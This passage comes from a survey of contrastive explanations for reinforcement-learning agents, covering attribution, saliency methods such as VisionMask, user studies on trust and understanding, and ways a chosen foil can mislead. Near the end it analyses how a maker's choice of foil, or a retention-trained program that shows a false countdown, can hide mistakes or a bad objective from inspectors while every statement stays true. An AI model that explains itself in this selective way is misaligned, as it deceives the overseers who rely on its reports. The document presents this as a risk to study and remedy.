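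The thesis also covers *semifactuals*, or "even if" explanations, which describe the most distant state in which the agent still makes the same choice. For the robot, one might be "I would take the bridge even if the risk were 19%". When only one feature changes, this locates the same threshold as "if the risk were 21%", but from the other side, and it makes the choice seem secure rather than open to change.

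### Which features favour the fact over the foil

A user may also ask what it was about the actual junction that favoured the bridge over the tunnel. Researchers usually answer this kind of question with *attribution*, which divides a score among the features of a state by comparing them with some baseline. To make the answer contrastive, the score has to be the difference between the two actions:

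D(s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, f)

Dividing up Q(s, a) alone can give the wrong reason. Suppose the robot usually reaches junctions where the bridge takes 6 steps, and carries parcels worth 10 points, with the tunnel and the risk the same as here. The bridge and the tunnel are then worth 2 points each. Today the bridge takes 4 steps and the parcel is worth 20 points.

| Feature | Usual | Today | Effect on the bridge's value | Effect on bridge minus tunnel |
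|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the parcel | 10 | 20 | +10 | 0 |
| Length of the bridge | 6 | 4 | +2 | +2 |
| Total | | | +12 | +2 |

A valuable parcel favours both routes equally, so it cancels out when we attribute the difference between the routes' values, leaving the short bridge as the only reason for the choice. Lipton's condition also rules out the parcel. Attributing the bridge's value alone would instead give the parcel as the main reason.

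*BXRL* defines a similar score for policies that choose actions with some probability:

m(π) = π(a | s) − π(f | s)

The paper suggests using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit, to find how much each feature contributes to this number. An exact Shapley calculation has to consider every subset of the features, and 20 features have about a million subsets. The paper also suggests tracing which training experiences raised the number, which would explain why the agent came to prefer the fact, but it implements neither idea.

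Probabilities also work poorly as a score for an agent that always takes its best action. The delivery robot's score is 1 at every junction where it takes the bridge, whether the bridge is ahead by 2 points or by 0.1, so small changes to the features don't affect it. Action values avoid this problem, as does the logarithm of π(a | s) / π(f | s) for a softmax policy, which equals the difference between the two actions' inputs to the softmax.

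### VisionMask

When an agent's state is an image, the features are pixels and the attribution is a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that mattered. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, present a program called VisionMask that learns to draw such maps by contrasting actions. It produces a map m for every action available to the agent, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. To test a map, the program keeps the highlighted pixels of the image s, replaces the rest with a plain background r, and shows the result to the agent:

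s′ = m × s + (1 − m) × r

The agent itself doesn't change. VisionMask trains on examples of its behaviour, with three aims.

- The map for the action the agent chose should lead it to choose that action again, while the maps for all the other actions should lead it away from that choice.
- With the chosen action's map inverted, so that only the unimportant pixels remain, the agent should have no preference between actions.
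- The maps should highlight as few pixels as possible. Otherwise a map of the whole image would satisfy the other two aims.

The program contrasts the chosen action with all the alternatives together. If the delivery robot saw through a camera, a user who expected the tunnel and a user who expected the robot to wait would get the same map for the bridge. The program also draws a map for the tunnel, but in a state where the robot took the bridge, training only pushes that map to make the bridge less likely. The map doesn't have to make the robot choose the tunnel, and Zuo and colleagues allow it to be blank. To answer a question about a named foil, the training would need to target the difference between the bridge's score and the tunnel's.

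Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods on Super Mario Bros, three Atari games, a 3D shooting game and a driving simulator. Their simplest test measures how often the agent makes the same choice when it sees only the highlighted pixels. VisionMask scored highest in all six environments, from 88% in the shooting game to almost 100% in the Atari game Seaquest. The next best method overall, Explainer, is an image-classifier method that also learns its maps, and it scored between 84% and 98%. Two older methods, which blur or alter small parts of the image and measure changes in the agent's output, scored 17% in Super Mario Bros.

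Another test added or removed pixels in order of importance and tracked the probability of the chosen action. VisionMask did best in every environment when pixels were added, and in all but Super Mario Bros when they were removed. Other methods beat it on how stable the maps were under small changes to the image, and usually on how few pixels the maps highlighted.

These tests show that the highlighted pixels are enough to produce the fact, but not that they explain why the agent rejected a particular foil, since a pixel can support both actions, as the parcel's value does. The main test also closely resembles VisionMask's training, which gives VisionMask an advantage over methods that don't train for that result.

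Zuo and colleagues showed 63 participants nine decisions with VisionMask's maps and asked whether the maps helped them understand the agent. More than 89% found them helpful. Participants didn't have to predict anything or compare VisionMask with another method, so the study measured their opinion of the maps, not what they learned from them.

The maps can also help find a state-based contrast. Zuo and colleagues erase some of the highlighted regions and run the agent again to see whether it acts differently. If erasing an enemy from the screen makes Mario walk instead of jump, the enemy was probably the reason for the jump. However, the edited image may show a situation that could never arise in the game, so the agent's reaction may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

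### Changing the agent instead of the state

The COUNTERPOL method mentioned earlier changes the policy itself. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, minimise |J(π) − R| + k × KL(π₀ ‖ π), where J is the average return, R is the target and k sets how strongly the Kullback–Leibler term holds the new policy π close to the original π₀. A half-trained Lunar Lander agent averaged 50 points and tended to drop quickly and land near the right-hand flag. With a target of 100, the new policy descended more steadily and landed further left, while with a target of 0 it went into free fall and missed the landing area. The target is a score, so the method can't answer a question about a named foil. *BXRL* proposes replacing the return with a measure of behaviour, such as the difference between two actions' probabilities, so that the user could name a foil. It doesn't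 implement this version, and it warns that several equally small changes may exist. If the measure covers only one state, the answer may also just restate the foil, for example that the policy would have to make the robot take the tunnel at this junction.

### What the robot gained and where its choice flips

The robot could give its user an outcome-based answer, such as "the bridge saves 4 points in time, which outweighs the 2 points I expect to lose through damage". It could also give a state-based answer, such as "I would have taken the tunnel if the risk of damage had been above 20%". The outcome-based answer shows what the robot gained, but the user has to work out how much the situation would need to change for the robot to choose the tunnel. The state-based answer gives that threshold but leaves out the trade-off behind it.

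The state-based answer is usually the better start for an owner who wants to contest the decision, because it identifies the evidence that would overturn the decision. An inspection would justify sending the robot through the tunnel if it put the risk at 25%, but not at 15%. The state-based answer helps only if it cites something the owner can check or change. An owner who accepts the 10% risk but thinks 20 points is too little for a damaged parcel needs the outcome-based answer, which shows how much weight the robot gave to damage.

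To predict what the robot will do next, a user needs to know where its choice changes, and the threshold gives this directly for junctions that differ only in risk. It fails when something else changes too. With a 10-step tunnel, the threshold rises to 30%, and a user who remembers "20%" will wrongly expect the robot to take the tunnel when the risk is 25%. The outcome-based answer is harder to apply but covers more cases, because someone who knows the penalty for each step and each accident can work out the choice at any junction. Gajcin and Dusparic tested whether people could predict an agent's actions, but they compared two methods that both give state-based answers, RACCER and GANterfactual-RL.

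Developers debugging an agent have reason to use both state-based and outcome-based contrasts. State-based contrasts can reveal that a decision depends on something irrelevant. Olson and colleagues used them to help people spot Atari agents that relied on artificial pixels the researchers had added to the screen. Outcome-based contrasts are better at revealing false expectations, as when Lin and colleagues' agent lost a game because it was saving money for a later attack.

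The two can be used together in the earlier example of the shortened tunnel. The developer learns from an up-to-date simulation that the robot is choosing the worse route. If the developer then searches for a tunnel length that would change the robot's choice and finds none, even at a single step, the robot's policy probably doesn't depend on the tunnel's length.

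## Whether contrastive answers help people: the user studies

Much of the case for contrastive answers comes from how people explain things to one another. Whether a machine's contrastive answers help people is a separate question, and "help" can mean several things. Suppose the delivery robot says it took the bridge because the bridge takes 4 steps rather than 8. The owner may like this answer, trust the robot more because of it, or become better at predicting what the robot will do at the next junction, and any of these can happen without the others.

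Researchers have measured all three. They have also tested whether explanations improve people's own skill at a task and whether they help people decide who is responsible for an accident. *Towards Accountability* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) compared several types of explanation for the behaviour of self-driving cars. The other studies come from papers whose methods appear in earlier sections.

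| Study | Year | Participants | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Waa and colleagues | 2018 | 82 | Preference |
| Omeiza and colleagues | 2021 | 101 | Understanding, assigning accountability |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 2022 | 51 | Time taken to predict the agent's move |
| Septon and colleagues | 2023 | 90 and 50 | Correct judgements of the agent's priorities |
| Amitai and colleagues | 2023 | 115 and 49 | Correct judgements of the agent's priorities |
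| Buçinca and colleagues | 2024 | 628 | People's own skill at the task |
| Zuo and colleagues | 2025 | 63 | Whether people found the explanation helpful |
| Winikoff | 2026 | 104 | Preference, trust, self-rated understanding |

### What people say they prefer

In their pilot study, van der Waa and colleagues showed people pairs of example explanations for the agent that crosses a grid while a monster hunts it. Participants chose the explanation in each pair that better helped them understand the agent, then said which properties had influenced their choices. They tended to prefer explanations that gave plenty of information and covered a whole policy rather than a single action.

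Van der Waa and colleagues caution that the grid was so simple that the best next move was usually obvious, and an explanation of one move may have seemed trivial. Some of the examples contrasted the agent's choice with its second-best option and others listed all the consequences, but the paper reports no results comparing the two. If anything, the preference for plenty of information counts against contrastive answers, which leave information out.

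The user study of VisionMask's pixel maps also measured only participants' opinions, although *Why the Agent Made that Decision* claims in its abstract that VisionMask significantly improves human understanding of agents.

Winikoff compared contrastive and complete explanations directly. He recruited people online and received 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who failed at least one attention check and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. There were three groups of about 35 people. One received complete explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none. Everyone read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. At the end, they all saw both kinds of explanation for every scenario and said which they preferred.

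| Scenario | What the system did | Reasons in the complete explanation | Reasons in the contrastive one | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | The ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| 2 | Mixed them by hand | 3 | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| 3 | Flipped the pancake with a spatula | 4 | It has a spatula | Complete |
| 4 | Flew towards a charging station | 4 | It was not at the station | Complete |
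| 5 | Handed over supplies | 7 | It is with the responder, has the supplies and has not delivered them | Not significant |
| 6 | Flew towards the depot | 7 | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | Split |

In each of the first four scenarios, the contrastive explanation gave a single reason, yet people preferred it in only two of them. Winikoff suspects that the foil was wrong in the pancake-flipping scenario. His program compared using the spatula with tossing the pancake, an alternative participants may not have considered. "I have a spatula" explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake, but anyone who wondered why it flipped the pancake then rather than later also needed to know that the first side was ready.

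Winikoff doesn't discuss the cause in the fourth scenario, but the same diagnosis fits. The drone said that it flew towards the station "instead of charging the battery because I was not at the charging station", but nobody would expect a drone to charge before it arrives. The answer also omits the obvious reason for the flight, the low battery. Unlike the answer about the spatula, this one named its foil, so naming an unlikely foil doesn't seem to be enough to make an answer satisfying.

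These preferences appeared only when people saw both versions. In the main part of the survey, each group saw only one type of explanation, and the groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of its quality or level of detail.

### Trust, and the comparison with no explanation

Winikoff also measured participants' trust in each system on a five-point scale. Participants trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with complete ones. The median with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. The medians with complete explanations were 3.0 and 3.17, but the paper is inconsistent about which median belongs to which system.

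But people who received no explanation also trusted the systems. Their median trust ratings were 3.33 for the pancake robot and 3.5 for the drone. The medians for contrastive explanations were only 0.17 higher, and neither type of explanation increased trust significantly. With about 35 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small benefit, so it doesn't show that contrastive explanations have no effect on trust.

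The scenarios may account for part of this result. Participants had already read that there was no mixer before they read that this was why the robot mixed by hand, and the description of the drone mentioned its low battery. The group without explanations could therefore work out most of the reasons for themselves, which a person watching a real robot often can't do.

In the third and fourth scenarios, people who received complete explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received no explanation. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence. He also cites a study by Frank Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. They speculated that this might be because the explanations told people what they already knew.

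Winikoff also says in his discussion that complete explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation, but that difference was not significant. The complete explanations for the drone also contained an apparent mistake. In the fifth and sixth scenarios, the drone's task was to deliver supplies to a first responder, but the complete explanation described the task as guiding the responder. The contrastive versions left out the task, so they didn't contain the mistake. Some of the difference in trust for the drone could therefore come from this error rather than from length.

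The results for understanding are weaker still. Participants rated their own understanding, and the contrastive group gave significantly higher ratings in only one scenario of six. If explanations had no effect at all, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

The paper reports no correction for multiple tests when it compares contrastive with complete explanations. A common and fairly strict correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.025 for the two tests of trust. The result for the pancake robot would still be significant (p = 0.009), but the result for the drone would not (p = 0.042).

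People's trust also varied with how much they trusted technology in general before they started. The correlation was 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone.

### Predicting the agent's next move

A prediction test does not rely on what people say about their own understanding. Narayanan and colleagues showed participants a maze with a marked position and asked which way the agent would move from there. Participants could use a decision tree, which led to an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the position.

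The complete tree always ended in one of the agent's actions. The contrastive tree compared the agent with a player called Alice, whose policy participants had memorised. Alice moves up in the lower half of the maze and down in the upper half, and stays put if something blocks her way. The contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice" where the agent would do the same as Alice, and in the agent's action elsewhere. Suppose the marked position is in the upper half, with a free square below it, and the contrastive tree ends in "same as Alice". The participant has to apply Alice's rule from memory to get "down", whereas the complete tree would have shown "down" directly.

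Small trees had 4 or 5 endpoints and large ones had 9 or 10. Each participant answered one question per combination of sizes for each type of tree. Narayanan and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and used response time as the main measure because they expected most answers to be correct.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier | Correct, complete | Correct, contrastive |
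|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. When the trees were equal in size or the complete one was smaller, people did better with the complete tree on speed, ease or both. They did about equally well with the contrastive tree only when it was about half the size of the complete one. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may have taken extra effort.

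That effort may be smaller outside the laboratory. Participants had learned Alice's policy only minutes earlier, although 98% still remembered it halfway through the contrastive questions. The owner who expects the robot to take the tunnel doesn't have to memorise that. The complete trees also had to fit on a screen, and Narayanan and colleagues think contrastive trees might do better against a much larger complete tree, which many real policies would need.

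The results apply mainly to people who are comfortable with this kind of puzzle, because the analysis excluded the 36 of 87 participants who failed the practice questions twice.

Narayanan and colleagues call the tree contrastive because it gives the agent's action only where it differs from Alice's. A robot describing its route this way might say, "I take the same route as you would, except at this junction, where I take the bridge." But both trees only describe what the agent does, without giving reasons. The study is therefore good evidence about describing a policy by its differences from another, but weaker evidence about answering "why this rather than that?"

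### Judging what an agent gives priority to

Amitai and colleagues developed COViz, which shows the fact and the foil in one video, and tested whether people could work out an agent's priorities from it. Three simulated cars earned points for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, but in different amounts. The first car, for example, earned 8 points for the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed. After seeing four moments from a car's drive, participants compared the rewards two at a time and said which mattered more to the car.

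In the first study, each person saw one of four kinds of material for all three cars. In the second, each person saw a different kind for each car and then ranked them. The second study left out the plain videos, which showed only what the car did.

| Material | Correct, study 1 | Satisfaction, study 1 (out of 7) | Correct, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain video | 31% | 5.40 | Not tested |
| COViz video of fact and foil | 42% | 4.90 | 40% |
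| Graph of expected rewards | 45% | 5.06 | 48% |
| COViz video and graph together | 64% | 5.29 | 63% |

Septon and colleagues ran nearly the same test but also let participants answer that the agent was indifferent between two rewards. With three options, guessing would score about 33%, and people who saw the plain video did no better. Adding the foil to the video raised the score to 42%, but the paper doesn't report whether this increase was significant. People who saw the video and graph together scored significantly higher than those who saw any other material.

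The graph alone showed the expected rewards of the car's chosen action. When Amitai and colleagues combined it with the video, they added the expected rewards of the foil. The combined group therefore saw two formats instead of one, and was also the only group that could compare the two actions' rewards. Testing both sets of rewards without a video would have shown how much of the improvement came from that comparison.

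The combination helped most with the first car, whose priorities were the hardest to judge. It had to change lanes to reach the right-hand lane, so people could mistake changing lanes for one of its priorities. Amitai and colleagues also cite an earlier study of a strategy game by Andrew Anderson and colleagues. In that study, people understood the agent significantly better than a control group only when they had both a breakdown of its rewards and a map of the parts of the screen that influenced it.

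Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what they had learned. In the first study, those who saw the plain video had the lowest scores and the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In the second study, 57% ranked the COViz video first and 53% ranked the combination last, even though people did best with the combination. One participant found it too confusing. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have raised their scores with it, but the first study did not have this problem and gave nearly the same result.

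Septon and colleagues found the same advantage for a combination of video and graph with Contrastive Highlights. The two papers have the same three researchers, nearly identical methods and very similar numbers of participants, so they may share data. It is safer to count them as one piece of evidence.

### Learning to make better decisions

An explanation can also teach people about the task itself. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca and colleagues worry that people who rely on a program's recommendations may lose their own skills or never develop them. They cite accountants who had relied on a program for years and whose loss of skill became apparent when their employer stopped using it. They also cite an experiment in which recommendations with explanations didn't improve people's own decisions, even though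 the explanations contained facts they could have learned from.

They argue that part of the problem is that such explanations list everything in favour of a recommendation and ignore what the person was thinking. Their alternative has four parts, which they tested on the task of recommending exercises:

- A task model chooses a recommendation, which is the fact.
- A model of people predicts what an average person would choose, which is the foil.
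- A third part finds the respects in which the two choices differ.
- A language model turns those differences into a readable explanation and adds common-sense knowledge to connect them.

For someone learning to choose routes for delivery robots, the program might recommend the bridge and predict that the learner would choose the tunnel. Its explanation would then cover only the differences between those two routes.

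Each of the 628 participants was in one of five groups. One group had no help from AI, and another got the usual explanations that list everything in favour of the recommendation. The other three groups each got contrastive explanations with a different foil: the predicted choice, a random choice, or the choice the participant had already made.

People who saw the predicted foil improved their own skill significantly more than those who got the usual explanations, and their decisions with the program's help were no less accurate. This is the clearest evidence for contrastive explanations in any of these studies, because the sample was large and the study measured what people could do rather than how they felt. But Buçinca and colleagues tested only short-term learning, so the benefit may fade.

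The predicted foil led to more learning than the random one, but the difference was only marginally significant. Some of the benefit may therefore come from focusing on a few differences, whatever the foil. People whose own earlier choices served as foils did not learn significantly more than people given predicted foils. This gives some reason to doubt Buçinca and colleagues' suggestion that predictions tailored to each person might help more than predictions for an average person.

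That comparison is harder to interpret because people in the personal-foil group had to decide before they saw the explanation. They also felt less competent, less autonomous and less connected to the AI than people who saw a predicted foil. This is a reason to predict the foil even when a program could ask the user for it, at least if it matters that people are willing to keep using the program.

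### Deciding who is responsible

In the driving study, Omeiza and colleagues compared explanations that answered different kinds of questions about a car's behaviour. According to Winikoff, people who got contrastive explanations did not understand the car significantly better than people who got ordinary "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

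One plausible reason is that deciding who is responsible requires knowing what else the car could have done. The answer "I braked because a cyclist was ahead" explains the braking. From "I braked rather than changing lane because a van was beside me", an investigator also learns that the car had no safe way round. Someone who only wants to know what the car was doing can learn enough from the first answer.

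### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies seems to come from their different tasks. To predict an agent's move from any position in a maze, people need to know its whole policy, and a contrast directly shows them only part of it. To learn from a mistake or judge an accident, they need to compare two options, and a contrast gives them that comparison. Comparison was also the task in a 2022 study by Amitai and Amir, which Narayanan and colleagues mention. People were better at choosing the stronger of two agents when they saw where the agents disagreed than when they saw a separate summary of each.

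Length also matters, but a shorter answer saves effort only if it still contains the reason the person needs. In the maze, a contrastive tree matched a complete one only when the contrastive tree was about half the size. With the simulated cars, people learned most from the material that contained the most information. Winikoff's participants were happy with a single reason when it was "I do not have a mixer" and unhappy when it was "I have a spatula".

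Whether that reason holds depends on the foil, and in most of the studies the researchers chose the foil without asking the participants. Amitai and colleagues used the agent's second-best action, Winikoff used foils from his goal-plan trees, and Narayanan and colleagues had people memorise one. A contrastive explanation is meant to answer someone's question, but most participants had not asked one. The nearest exception is the study by Buçinca and colleagues, which used one group's own choices as foils. The results may therefore understate how useful contrastive answers are to someone who asks, "Why the bridge rather than the tunnel?"

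The results for trust need a different kind of caution, because more trust is an improvement only when the agent deserves it. In all six of Winikoff's scenarios, the system acted sensibly. But the delivery robot that still used the tunnel's length from before it was shortened chose the worse route. Its answer, "the bridge takes 4 steps rather than 8", would be brief, contrastive and easy to believe, and would persuade the owner to accept the worse route. Buçinca and colleagues cite several studies in which people followed incorrect advice from AI systems that explained their advice. A better test would show people a mixture of good and bad decisions and count how often they accept each kind. A helpful explanation should lead them to accept more of the good decisions and fewer of the bad ones.

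## How the choice of foil can mislead

A contrastive answer can leave the user with a false belief even if every statement in it is true. The answer includes only the reasons that distinguish the agent's action from the foil, so a badly chosen foil can exclude the reason the user most needed. It can also mislead if the foil was impossible, or if the agent knows little about the foil or never compared it with the chosen action.

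### The user had a different foil in mind

Suppose the user asks why the robot took the bridge and means "rather than the tunnel", but the robot assumes "rather than waiting". It answers that the bridge gets the parcel there sooner. The bridge is also faster than the tunnel, so the user accepts the answer and concludes that the robot considered only time. The priest who questioned Willie Sutton could tell at once that Sutton had misunderstood him, but nothing in the robot's answer shows this user that the robot misunderstood the question.

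The best evidence on the effects of a mismatched foil comes from *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, which compared predicted foils with random ones. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, and both kinds of foil appeared on screen as the choice that "many people" would make.

In a later test without help, people who had seen predicted foils answered 47% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for random foils and 39% for explanations with no foil. The gap between predicted and random foils was not quite significant (p = 0.09). It might be larger in other settings, because even a random exercise suited the fictional person in some way, whereas a random medical treatment would usually be useless.

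Participants who saw random foils felt just as competent and independent as those who saw predicted ones, even though the foils were in plain view. This weakens the case for the simplest remedy, which is to state the foil in the answer. "I took the bridge rather than waiting" adds three words and exposes the misunderstanding, but the user still has to notice it and object.

Stating the foil therefore works better if the user can also change it, for example by picking "tunnel" from a list under the answer. An optional correction afterwards requires less of users than deciding before they see the explanation, which one of Buçinca and colleagues' groups had to do. None of the user studies tested such a correction, though, and it can't help a user who doesn't know that the tunnel exists unless the list includes it.

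### The foil makes the agent look good

After an accident on the bridge, the robot's maker may want to defend the robot's choice. Each wait before crossing loses a point, so the maker can report an advantage of any size by choosing how many waits to compare against. Crossing the bridge immediately scores 10 points more than waiting ten times first, but only 2 more than taking the tunnel. If workers have shortened the tunnel and made it the better route, crossing the bridge immediately still scores higher than waiting, and a maker who mentions only that comparison conceals the robot's mistake without saying anything false.

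*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that the person giving an explanation may want to create trust while the person receiving it wants to understand. It argues that a malicious explainer could discourage someone from contesting a decision by choosing what to compare it with, but it doesn't test this.

Later evidence comes from classifiers, where the choice is usually which changed input to report. Suppose a bank's program refuses a woman a loan, but would have approved it if she had earned $500 more or if she had been a man. A bank that mentions only the income gives a true explanation but hides the discrimination. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) attributes this problem to the incompleteness of such explanations, which also makes them easy to understand.

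It is also easy to do in practice. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites empirical work in which people could often select an explanation that left out a particular feature. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals and lets its operator list the features an explanation may use. If the operator removes gender from the list, no explanation will reveal discrimination by gender.

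The maker of an agent has this freedom and can usually choose the foil as well, because agents tend to have more than two options. The same manipulation would probably work, but these papers don't test self-serving foils for agents.

The exercise experiment comes closest to testing this, because its program was set to give wrong recommendations in 4 of the 14 tasks. In those tasks the predicted foil was always wrong too, so the explanation compared one poor choice with another. People who saw it followed the wrong recommendation 58% of the time, the same rate as people whose explanations had no foil, so the poor foil made no noticeable difference to how often they were misled. Across all the groups with AI help, accuracy on these tasks was 14%, compared with 29% for people working alone. Other groups saw a random foil or their own first choice, either of which could be correct, and they followed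 the wrong recommendation 54% and 59% of the time. Those averages mix correct foils with wrong ones, so they don't show whether a strong foil would have helped people notice the error.

One remedy is to show several foils, chosen by a rule rather than by the robot's maker. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) compares a robot's choice with the action that would have been best for each type of reward alone. At the junction, the bridge is best for time and the tunnel for avoiding damage. The tunnel therefore appears in the explanation even if the robot has no information about its user and the maker would rather leave the tunnel out.

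This method still depends on how the maker divided the reward. If noise from the bridge disturbs people living nearby but the reward ignores noise, no foil will reveal the problem. An outside investigator who can run the agent with their own foils offers better protection, but needs access that the maker may not want to give.

### The fact and the foil share a cause

A foil can also hide a reason even when everyone is honest and the robot understands the question, as the separate values for each type of reward show.

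| Type of reward | Bridge | Wait | Tunnel | Bridge minus wait | Bridge minus tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −4 | −5 | −8 | +1 | +4 |
| Damage | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Delivery | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | +1 | +2 |

If the user asks why the robot didn't wait, the only difference between crossing now and waiting is one point for time. The risk of damage cancels out, because a robot that waits once still crosses the bridge afterwards. If the user asks why it didn't take the tunnel, the explanation includes the risk. The danger is the same in both cases, but someone who asks only about waiting will never hear that the bridge can damage the robot.

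This is how Lipton's difference condition is meant to work. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates its appeal with a program that labels a picture "crow". When a user asks why it didn't choose "magpie", the answer can leave out the beak and feathers, since the user already knows that the picture shows a bird. But if the picture really shows a black plastic kite, the user needs to hear about the features that the program mistook for a beak and feathers, and asking about "magpie" excludes them from the answer. The condition is safe only when the user knows about the shared causes and accepts them.

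The omission is more serious when both actions serve the same bad objective. Suppose a company trains a program to handle customers who want to cancel their subscriptions, and rewards it mainly for keeping them subscribed.

| Action | Customers kept | Complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a false "offer ends soon" countdown | 30 | −2 | 28 |
| Hide the cancel button | 30 | −5 | 25 |
| Show the cancel button clearly | 5 | 0 | 5 |

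The program shows the countdown. If an inspector asks why it did this rather than hide the button, the answer is that fewer customers complain, which makes the program sound considerate. The answer omits the 30 points for keeping customers because both tricks earn them. Keeping customers appears in the answer only when the foil is the honest option, compared with which the countdown gains 25 points for keeping customers and loses 2 for complaints. Winikoff's filter for agents with explicit goals would hide the objective in the same way, since it drops any goal that lies above both the fact and the foil.

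The arithmetic implies that such reasons drop out, but no one has tested whether people then form false beliefs about the agent. The nearest evidence is that people preferred the complete explanation in Winikoff's pancake-flipping scenario.

The obvious remedy is to add the shared causes, as in "waiting would have taken one step longer, and both options carry a 10% risk of damage". Adding all of them restores the complete explanation, so a designer needs a rule for choosing which to include. Reporting only shared risks would reveal the danger on the bridge but not the subscription program's objective, which counts in favour of both tricks. Reporting every shared reason that is larger than the gap between the options would reveal both, but it would also include the 20 points for delivery, which nobody asked about. Some extra length may be acceptable, since people in the maze study by Narayanan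 and colleagues handled complete explanations about as well as much shorter contrastive ones.

Comparing the choice with the best action for each type of reward also helps here. Showing the button clearly is the best action for avoiding complaints, so it becomes a foil, and the comparison exposes the bad objective. This fails if every available action serves that objective equally well, because no comparison between them can reveal it.

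### The foil was impossible

Suppose the tunnel is closed and the robot, asked why it didn't go that way, replies that the bridge takes 4 steps and the tunnel takes 8. The lengths are correct, but the user will assume that the robot could have taken the tunnel and preferred not to. A user who wants the robot to take the tunnel might then spend an afternoon adjusting the penalty for damage, when only opening the tunnel would help.

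A simulation that ignores the tunnel closure causes the opposite problem. After an accident on the bridge, it would show the robot passing safely through the tunnel, and the robot would look reckless for taking the only open route.

Miller recommends telling the user when a foil was infeasible, so the agent should check feasibility before making any comparison. The check needs an accurate model of what the agent can do, and the answer needs to name the obstacle. "The tunnel wasn't available" could mean that it was flooded, or that the company has banned its robots from the tunnel to avoid paying a toll. The difference matters because the owner of a damaged parcel may well want to contest the ban, which, unlike the flood, was the company's decision.

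An earlier choice by the agent may also have made the foil impossible. A robot that reaches the junction with enough battery for only five steps can't take the tunnel. "My battery was too low" is a correct answer, but the robot's earlier decision not to recharge still needs explaining. The robot should therefore say when the foil stopped being possible, which requires a record of its earlier states and actions.

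### The agent has hardly tried the foil

An agent that learns from experience knows most about the actions it takes often, and a foil is by definition an action it didn't take. *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making* (2020) repeats a standard result about Q-learning, a common way to learn action values. Its estimates are guaranteed to become correct for every state and action only if the agent tries every combination infinitely often, and real training stops long before that.

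*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) describes an agent with two actions, left for a reward of 0.1 and right for a reward of 1. Its value estimates for both start at 0, and it always takes the action with the higher estimate, choosing at random when they are equal. If it tries left first, as it does half the time, the estimate for left rises above 0 and stays there, so the agent never tries right. If someone then asks "why left rather than right?", the agent can truthfully report that left has the higher estimated value, although right is worth ten times as much.

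The delivery robot could make the same mistake. Suppose its estimates start at 0 and it averages what each action has earned. If its first trip is over the bridge and goes well, it will almost certainly keep using the bridge. The bridge's estimate settles near 14 while the tunnel's stays at 0, so the robot reports that the bridge is about 14 points better than the tunnel, when the true difference is 2.

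Agents that learn from a fixed record of past decisions can't try actions missing from that record. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) explains that errors in the estimated values of these actions build up because the agent calculates some estimates from others. It therefore trains the agent to rank actions in the record above missing ones. This can improve the agent's choices, which depend only on the ranking, but a foil missing from the record may then have a low value because training pushed it down, not because anyone observed a bad result. In that case, the size of the gap between its value and the chosen action's value means very little.

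Simulating the foil only partly helps. As *BXRL* points out, a policy can behave arbitrarily in situations it never visits. If a simulator forces the robot into the tunnel and then returns control to a policy that has never been there, the robot may stop every few steps, and the tunnel will then look slow because the robot is bad at using it.

These errors are well established in research on learning, but the papers that describe them don't measure how often they distort explanations. An agent can at least report how much experience it has of each option and how uncertain the gap is. A trip over the bridge scores 16 or −4, with a standard deviation of

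20 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 6

After n trips, the standard error of the average is 6/√n. If the robot knows that the tunnel is worth exactly 12, it needs about 36 trips over the bridge to bring the standard error down to 1, half the 2-point gap. After 9 trips, the standard error is 2, as large as the gap, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

If the robot has never entered a tunnel, it should say so instead of giving a number. Even a correct standard error covers only chance variation in the trips. It does not show that workers have since shortened the tunnel.

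### The agent never compared the two

The explanation "I took the bridge rather than the tunnel because it was shorter" can make it sound as if the robot considered both routes when it did not. An agent with action values does at least calculate a number for each option and choose the option with the highest number. Other agents have a policy network that turns the current state directly into probabilities, without working out where either route leads. The step counts in the explanation, 4 for the bridge and 8 for the tunnel, may come entirely from a simulation that someone ran afterwards.

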